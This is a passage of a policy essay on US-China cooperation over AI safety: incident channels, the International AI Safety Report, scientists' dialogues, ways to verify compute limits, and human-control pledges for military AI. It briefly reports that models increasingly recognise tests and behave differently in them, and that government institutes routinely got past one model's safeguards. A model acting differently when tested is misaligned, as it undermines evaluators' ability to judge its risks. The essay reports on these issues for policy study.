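The form is the easier project, and it could build on existing laws. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), notes that California, New York and China all require companies to report serious incidents, with New York setting a deadline of about 72 hours. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel, which would be easier to use if both defined an incident the same way.

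The two countries could still cooperate on the weapons test by agreeing on what it should measure and how to describe the results, while each kept its own questions secret. GCSP expects governments to classify some tests of this kind and scientists to standardise others for open use. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early trials of secure computing environments in which a tester can examine a model without revealing the test data.

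### Locks for a rival's weapons

In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union about *permissive action links*, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States used them to stop its own troops, or anyone who stole a weapon, from using it without permission. The Americans had a selfish reason to share the idea, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

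The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in his 2024 article *Keep your enemies safer* that whether rivals can share a safety technology depends partly on how complex it is. One country can share a simple device by describing the idea and letting the other's engineers build their own. A complicated device also requires know-how that is hard to write down, so engineers from both countries have to work together for some time, and they may learn about each other's weapons in the process. That collaboration requires trust between the scientists as well as political will.

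Later events fit his argument quite well. By the 1990s the locks were much more sophisticated and more closely integrated with the weapons. When China asked for help with them, the United States refused because it feared revealing too much about its own designs. In the same decade, American and Russian laboratories worked together to secure nuclear material in Russia, and their scientists got to know one another through repeated visits. But Russia was also much friendlier by then, so trust between scientists was not the only change.

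AI safety techniques differ from bomb locks in at least two ways. Many of them change the model itself and may improve it, as human feedback did, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The Americans also had a working lock to describe, and nobody has an equivalent for frontier AI. In 2024, for example, the British and American institutes routinely got past the safeguards on Anthropic's model. Rivals would mostly have to share unfinished research, which is closer to the complicated kind of transfer.

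Some AI safety ideas are still simple enough to explain in a paragraph. One is to remove dangerous biology from a model's training text so that the model never learns it. A government could recommend this to a rival without sharing its list of what to remove.

### The International AI Safety Report

The expert review that governments agreed on at Bletchley became the *International AI Safety Report*. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. A panel of government nominees comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide the report's content.

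The United States and China each nominated a member of the panel for the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024. China nominated Yi Zeng, and the American nominee came from the Commerce Department. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, again with nominees from both governments.

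The United States dropped out before the second edition, published in February 2026. The report lists nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), and Bengio confirmed that Washington had declined to back it. Individual Americans still took part. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, was a senior adviser, as were Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed a draft, but no Chinese company did. Rivalry does not obviously explain the two largest gaps, the American government and Chinese industry. The Trump administration had been backing away from international bodies generally.

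Bengio and colleagues found that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Tests before release had also become less reliable because models more often recognised a test and behaved differently in it. Testers in both countries face that problem and could discuss it without exchanging weapons knowledge.

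The contributors made no policy recommendations, and governments that nominated someone to the panel did not have to accept the findings. Bengio told Transformer that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

### The scientists' own talks

Scientists who met outside government went further and made recommendations. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are an *unofficial dialogue* between experts who do not speak for their governments. Diplomats often call such talks track two. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from Russell's research centre, CHAI, reports that Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang convened the first meeting. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined later ones.

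| Meeting | Main points of agreement |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | The world needs coordinated safety research and governance to prevent unacceptable risks to humanity |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI, such as no copying or improving itself without human approval and no help with weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good", and countries should prepare together for emergencies |
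| Shanghai, July 2025 | Advanced AI may come to act against its developers' intentions, and countries should cooperate to keep it under control |
| London, April 2026 | Governments should act together against AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* says the Venice meeting reached the most substantive consensus up to that point. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the dialogues' own account, shows that by the Shanghai meeting the subject had moved to AI that does not share its developers' aims.

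The London statement is more specific. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") reproduces it in full. The scientists predicted that within a year, people with very few resources could carry out some cyberattacks that had previously required a state. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for cyber capabilities. A model that crossed one would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay the release. They called for "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

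The scientists also chose a danger that both governments could oppose. At Geneva in 2024, the Americans had accused China of misusing AI. The London statement, as Tsinghua AIR published it, concerns only "non-state actors", which the scientists define as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities. It leaves out what either country's army or intelligence services might do with AI. That made agreement easier, but it also excluded state hackers, who are among the most capable in the world.

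The scientists' advice on testing is close to the ratings in the table. They wanted each leading country to develop its own ability to test models for cyber and biological dangers, and did not ask the United States and China to share a weapons test. They did want the leading countries to share warning signs of attacks and coordinate checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The advice doesn't independently support the ratings, though, because Bengio worked on both.

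### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, Singapore invited scientists from around the world to agree on which safety problems most needed research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring them and intervening after release. The attendees included researchers from leading American companies and academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

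Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Yao, Zhang, Lan Xue of Tsinghua and Bowen Zhou of the Shanghai AI Laboratory were on the steering committee with Russell and other Americans. This time Chinese industry was well represented, with staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group contributing alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Staff from several governments' AI safety institutes and from a think tank under China's industry ministry also contributed. The contributors' list includes no one from the American government's testing centre.

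The participants added a fourth area, preparing society for failures that nobody manages to prevent. They also agreed on ten principles for AI agents, drawing on practice in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. One is that an agent should have access only to what it needs for its task, so an agent that sorts email should not be able to make payments. Chinese and American companies can adopt this rule from each other without revealing how they train their models.

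Participants used the work of Bucknall and colleagues to identify "areas of mutual interest", and compared AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share information on aviation safety. The comparison somewhat understates the security risk of sharing AI safety research. An air crash hurts both companies' business, and a better autopilot does not help either government break into the other's networks, whereas AI safety research might.

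### Who acted on the advice

Some evidence suggests that the Chinese participants have influence at home. MIRI notes that the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association include Yao, Xue and Yi Zeng. All three had taken part in these international efforts, but they were prominent government advisers before most of the meetings. Their positions therefore show that they can reach officials, but not that the meetings changed anyone's mind.

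Chinese officials now describe some of the dangers in similar terms. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, reports that the chair's statement at the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai each July, called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminals. The scientists proposed something similar in London in April 2026 and may have influenced the wording, or both groups may have been reacting to the same rapid improvement in AI's hacking abilities. The legal compact the scientists asked for has not followed.

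The US administration withdrew from the international report, but some American politicians support cooperation on AI safety. According to Tsinghua AIIG, another Tsinghua institute, Senator Bernie Sanders joined a discussion with Chinese and American scholars and said governments should work together against catastrophic risks. Sanders has proposed strict limits on AI, but Congress has not passed them.

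Companies have done more, though seldom because of the scientists. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The main reasons were the Seoul pledge and European and Californian law. In China, 17 companies had signed voluntary safety commitments by the end of 2024, organised by the think tank that later contributed in Singapore. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks, with help from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation involved in the Singapore work. But according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Chinese developers acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted it.

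The main obstacle may be weak incentives rather than a lack of shared research. The participants in Singapore concluded in 2026 that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. They thought developers needed stronger incentives to use those methods. Creating such incentives is a matter for governments and courts more than for scientists.

### Does talking help the rival?

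Some people oppose these exchanges because they think China will learn from them. Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998, is a rough precedent. Bucknall and colleagues write that American ventures of this kind significantly boosted China's technology industry. The laboratory's first head later founded a Chinese AI company. In 2015 a team there invented residual networks, a way to train much deeper neural networks. Developers everywhere adopted the method, so the United States benefited too.

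However, that laboratory existed to advance AI and employed people for years, whereas the dialogues last a few days and deal mostly with published research. A participant could still accidentally reveal something sensitive over dinner, and outsiders could not check whether this had happened. The sensible precaution is to choose subjects in advance, as companies do when they discuss safety with competitors.

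Critics also complain that the meetings lend China respectability, because Beijing can cite them as proof that it takes safety seriously while it continues to use AI for surveillance and censorship. Chinese participants are less independent than most of their Western counterparts, since several advise the government and some work for it. Those ties also make them worth talking to, because an American scientist who wants a warning to reach Chinese leaders needs to speak to someone they listen to. The scientist should assume that anything else said at the meetings may reach those leaders too.

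The meetings probably add little to China's standing. Trump travelled to China twice in 2026, and a visit from an American president confers much more prestige than a statement by computer scientists. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) argues more broadly that rival powers have contained nuclear and cyber threats and should do the same with AI. The record on cyber threats is not very reassuring, but refusing to talk would not have improved it.

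Staying away also has a drawback. After the United States stopped sending a nominee to the international report's panel, China's nominee could still comment on the draft of the 2026 edition, but the American government had nobody on the panel to reply.

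## Checking commitments without seeing a rival's models

A limit on frontier AI would need checking in a way that a joint scientific report does not, because a government that held back its own companies would want to know that its rival was doing the same. It would also want to avoid exposing its own models, data and chip designs in return, which is the transparency–security trade-off again.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Each side has to check that what its rival declares is true and that the rival hasn't left anything out. Most proposals start with compute, since chips are easier to count than models.

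### The arithmetic of a compute limit

Take a rule that no training run may use more than 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's executive order required companies to report. On chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of that size takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. A company with 100,000 chips could finish in 29 days. With fewer chips it would need longer, and under a lower limit it could break the rule sooner:

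| Limit on a training run | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10²⁶ | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10²⁵ | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds can therefore estimate how soon its owner could reach the limit. Electricity use offers a second check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip in 2023, use about 10 megawatts. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would use around 70 gigawatt-hours, however many chips shared the work.

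Sharing either figure reveals nothing about the model, but it also doesn't show what the chips were doing. A data centre can use as much electricity in a month of answering customers' questions as in a month of training a new model. From outside, an inspector can learn only the size of the largest training run that could have taken place.

Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit on computation. If new methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. That would take 100,000 chips just over three days. The developer would stay within the limit while building a model with the abilities the limit was meant to prevent. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each cut would extend it to smaller sites and make cheating harder to spot.

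Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, by training it further on difficult problems or letting it run longer on each question. A limit on the main run covers neither method, so someone could take an open-weight model and spend all the permitted compute on improving it. A separate limit on later training would help, but running a model longer on each question looks much like ordinary customer use.

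### Counting chips and data centres

Counting chips is the least intrusive method, and a government can do some of it without the other side's help. It discloses where chips are, how many there are and who owns them. New chips are the easiest to count. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip as it left.

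Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the others. Investigators may still not know which building a chip is in, even when they know who owns it. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and the ones it has identified hold 15% of the chips.

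Satellites can help find big data centres because these need unusual cooling equipment. In one trial, a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. This was a single study, and nobody was trying to hide the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively concealed a site, nobody could rule out a hidden data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

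Counting chips can support a high limit on training compute reasonably well, but not a low one. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would have to run for 289 days to reach the limit, during which an employee might talk or a spy might notice. Under a limit of 10²⁴, it would need only three days, and a site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, would need a month.

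### Records and random samples

To learn what known chips are doing, inspectors need records from the operator and a way to catch false ones. One method is to repeat some of the work. The developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training and records the data it used in between. A computer that both sides trust then repeats a few randomly chosen stretches and compares the results. Inspectors can also compare the total declared work with power readings. If the readings imply 2.9 million chip-days and the records account for only 2 million, the operator needs to explain the difference.

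The difficulty is checking these records without handing them to a rival. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing a device on every cable between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world. The device calculates a *hash* of the data passing through, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data and from which the data is practically impossible to recover. The rival receives only the hashes. Later it picks some at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the rival.

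If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

By checking 3,200 records, inspectors would have a 96% chance of detecting an operator who had falsified one record in a thousand. That chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one. But if only one record in 100,000 were false, the chance of detection would fall to about 3%.

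Even a perfect device of this kind would not stop an operator from doing secret work inside the building. It is meant to make it very hard to get the results out, and it depends on guards to ensure there are no other connections. Cankaya and colleagues leave open which work an agreement should allow. Repeating the work is also an unsolved problem, since AI chips don't always produce exactly the same answer twice. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat might exploit that tolerance.

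### A secret test on a secret model

Some newer chips offer *confidential computing*, which encrypts or isolates data while a program uses it, so that even the machine's owner can't see it. In a joint test of a model's biological weapons risks, for example, both sides would first inspect and approve the testing program. One side would then supply the questions and the other the model, and the hardware would release only the score.

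The result would show that the agreed program had given that score to that model, but not that the developer later released the same model or that the model had performed as well as it could. Some models already behave differently when they recognise a test. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that the confidentiality is unlikely to withstand every attack a determined state could make. Each government would also worry that the other's suppliers had tampered with the chips.

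The two countries could build and guard a data centre together for checking commitments, perhaps in a neutral country. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) builds one of its schemes around such a centre. It would need to be large enough only to check samples and run tests, not to train a frontier model. Both sides could examine the equipment before either put any secrets into it.

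A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method that lets someone show they did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers they used. A developer could in principle prove that a declared training run had stayed below 10²⁶ operations, or that a model had failed a weapons test, and the rival could check the proof on its own computers. But producing such a proof takes far more computation than the original work, so it is not yet practical for a full frontier training run. The proof also covers only the work that the developer declares, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips.

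### How ready the tools are

Experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to develop secure hardware that two rival states could rely on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates in June 2025. Optimists thought reaching production at scale would cost tens of millions of dollars and take two years, while pessimists thought it was impossible.

A month later, Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that developers would learn to train large models across many small sites. Baker and colleagues were also fairly hopeful, and described six methods that might each eventually catch violations on its own. Three use technology built into the chips or attached to them, and a cheat could probably get round these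 until researchers have done much more work. The other three are whistleblowing schemes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start these sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty.

Small trials have since begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the British engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot system it is building to repeat declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes what it finds, including failures. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. That is a modest sum in an industry that builds data centres with 100,000 chips, but a rack is much smaller than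 a data centre, and none of the trials involves two rival governments.

By late 2026, researchers had more designs but still no finished system. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) listed 28 possible ways to check limits on research, such as reviewing training code, and noted that some were not ready to use. In November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers found that the available methods varied in maturity and needed further testing (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026).

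Governments could enforce a pause on AI training without workload verification tools, but only crudely. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-specialist's review, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, because inspectors can confirm that a building has no power. Better tools would let owners switch the chips back on for permitted work, which would make a pause much cheaper.

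### What a strict limit would require

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The upper limit is a hundredth of the one in the worked example. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

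Such a low limit would require inspecting very small sites. The draft would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities and companies can afford. At the speed used above, they could perform 10²² operations in 18 days but would need about five years for 10²⁴. The rule makes it hard to break the ban with a single small cluster, though someone could still combine several.

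Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips elsewhere, using sales records, power use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. The draft treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, because otherwise developers could keep improving their models while staying below the limit. Checking compliance with this restriction is more intrusive still, since researchers can have ideas without using any chips. The draft treaty relies on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

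Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up the American lead, forgoing useful AI and risking leaks of secrets through inspections. They consider this better than a substantial chance of human extinction. Someone who puts that chance much lower could reasonably disagree. Other proposals set the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The 10²⁷ limit would be far easier to check, because even 100,000 chips would need most of a year to exceed it, but it would also allow much more powerful models.

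### Missing tools or missing will?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Vice President Vance raised a similar concern about countries in a 2025 interview quoted by Cankaya and colleagues. Asked about a pause, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well. If that is the real objection, a reliable way to check whether China had paused would remove it.

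The companies that build verification tools naturally agree. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, has urged Britain to fund the work, and in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* he admits his commercial interest.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, think the tools are a distraction. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they propose that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with access to read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. Most companies already keep detailed logs, so this would need no new technology. Choussat and Khoja accept that inspections would expose trade secrets, but argue that spies and departing employees already carry many of these between the two countries. American and Russian inspectors once counted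 warheads in each other's bases, and the researchers see no reason why others could not check work logs.

Such inspections would probably catch most large violations. But a visiting engineer might well learn how to build a better model by reading a company's code, whereas inspectors don't learn how to build better warheads by counting them. The US government would not even discuss its technology protection policies at Geneva, so it is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read American companies' code. A severe shock might change such attitudes, as Choussat and Khoja expect.

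The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an agreement needs more political will when its inspections reveal more. A government that had to disclose only hashes and test scores could agree while trusting its rival very little. Harack and colleagues give a precedent from the end of the Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles widened the range of possible agreements and helped make the INF Treaty possible. American and Soviet scientists also tested nuclear verification methods together. However, relations were improving at the time, so political will may have led to better tools as well as being helped by them.

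Verification tools cannot make governments want limits, and neither the US nor China proposed a cap on frontier AI in 2023 or 2024. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues consider a broad agreement unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean and see a benefit in joint restraint. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for the treaty they drafted does not yet exist.

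There is still a case for building the tools first. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which both countries keep acquiring chips. As their stocks grow, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the level at which the pause began, so the other has less time to respond. If governments wait for a crisis to start a five-year research programme, the tools will arrive too late to help. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. The talks would be well suited to this work if Bucknall and colleagues are right that rivals can safely share this kind of research.

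The United States and China could also begin with something easier to check than a limit. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, considers a bargain in which both countries accept some monitoring of data centres but remain free to build whatever they like. Each would get earlier warning of a sudden advance by the other. The bargain would not slow either country down, and a false reading would be less serious than under a treaty that set limits, where it might lead one side to abandon its own restraint.

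## Human control of weapons and incident alerts

By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and had agreed to set up a line for warning each other of AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary also reported an understanding that people should take part in major military decisions. Neither country has to open its data centres or reveal its technology to keep these promises, so the transparency–security trade-off hardly applies to them. But the governments have not agreed on any way to check that the promises are kept.

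### Why the safety summits avoided weapons

The Bletchley and Seoul summits were mostly meetings of technology ministers, who discussed AI models that companies sell to the public. Defence ministries would have been much harder to bring to an agreement, since generals may worry that accepting limits on targeting software could make them lose a war. States also had a separate forum in Geneva, where they had met since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human help.

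Neither power offered much on human control of weapons. In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five characteristics: they are lethal, run entirely without human control, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn to exceed human expectations. If the ban applies only to weapons with all five, it would cover very few that an army would want to build. The United States opposed a new treaty. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike.

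In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first of a separate series of summits on military AI, at The Hague. On the summit's last day, the United States launched a political declaration of its own, which it revised that November. Governments that endorse the declaration promise to review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of AI, train operators not to trust a system too readily, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Vice President Harris announced in London, on the day the Bletchley summit opened, that about 30 countries supported the declaration. Nearly 60 had joined by the end of 2024.

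| Text | United States | China | On human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | People remain responsible for decisions made with AI |
| American political declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Operators use appropriate care and can deactivate a system |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Includes human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
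| Biden–Xi statement, Lima, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | People remain responsible for AI-powered weapons |

As at the civilian summits, China endorsed the vaguest text but not the more detailed ones. At A Coruña, in Spain, the United States did not endorse the text either, and only 35 of the 85 countries there did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, unwilling to restrict themselves if their adversaries would not. That may be true of many of them, but the Trump administration was also rejecting international texts on civilian AI.

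### One sentence about nuclear weapons

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account of the meeting included the same commitment. Both governments also said military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly.

The United States had wanted this promise for some time. It had made a similar one with Britain and France in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to match it. The Lima sentence was something of an exception, since China accepted a promise about AI and nuclear weapons even though it had suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024.

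The Lima statement was narrower than the 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision. A Cold War incident shows why that difference could matter. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning. Petrov's role was to inform the people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A country could give that role to an AI system and still keep the Lima promise, as long as a person gave the final order.

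The statement also leaves out conventional weapons, the selection of targets, and cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Neither government defined *human control*. A president with ten minutes to act on a computer's warning is formally in control but has little chance to find out whether it is wrong.

The promise of human control had almost no depth, by Downs and colleagues' measure, for the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy already required a human in the loop. It probably had little for China, where the leadership has long kept nuclear weapons under tight central control. No leader has much reason to let a machine start a nuclear war without their approval. The statement was still the two presidents' first agreement on any restraint in the military use of AI, and other governments can quote it back to them.

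### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) states first that the two countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026) thought the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. But the leaders discussed an official AI dialogue without formalising it, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026).

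Asia Times (2026) reports that many Chinese commentators speculated over the summer that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was getting ahead. American officials have often had a similar suspicion, that China uses safety talks to catch up.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Both men were there for trade consultations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presents the AI talks as part of these. In Geneva in 2024, by contrast, a White House technology official had led the American side. Bessent told reporters that the two countries now had an AI dialogue and might hold another round in two months. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

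In public, Trump was much less interested in rules. That week he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, shortly before he received Xi at the White House, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same way. With Trump beside him, Xi then said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Trump's public position and his administration's private diplomacy did not fully match.

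China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump"), makes Trump sound more cooperative. In it he says that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep up their dialogue and work together more. Trump may well have said both things. A president can agree to talk about AI without agreeing to any limit on it, and that is roughly what the two governments announced on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, quotes their statements together:

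| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
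| Warning line | A communication channel "for SI incidents" | A communication channel "for AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text does not use the term. This difference could cause trouble in an alert system, because an official who did not want to report an accident could take the term in its usual sense and claim that no superintelligent machine was involved. The two governments could prevent this by stating in writing that the term means AI in general.

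China also announced an agreement for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). This agreement was separate from both the eight outcomes and the AI channel. It is unclear which line an officer would use if an AI system on a warship malfunctioned.

### What Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen

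On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share testing methods and create the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The American agenda he set out also included pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary listed none of this.

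Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. After returning, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted by AsiaOne. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are three different promises. The first covers every military decision, though its wording seems to imply that the machine decides and a person is merely involved. The last covers only the launch of a major operation, after which AI could presumably choose the individual targets.

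The Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), contains none of them. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more, guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's account, Xi speaks of artificial intelligence and Trump of super intelligence. The agreement it attributes to both men is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

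Both governments published the same commitment after Lima, but only the United States published one after Shenzhen. China's silence does not show that Bessent was wrong, since governments often leave things out of these accounts. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons than the Lima statement but is supported by a much weaker text. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

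The next round of the AI dialogue was due that month. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date. A week later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) described the round only as scheduled for November in his Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next"). By early December neither government appears to have announced that it had taken place. Officials may have met quietly around the Shenzhen summit, or counted the leaders' conversation there as the exchange. If they did neither, they missed the first deadline they had set.

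Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters reported, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that the meeting would cover the tariff truce and cuts in duties on about $30 billion of imports from each country. Nobody has announced an AI agreement for Miami.

### How an alert would work

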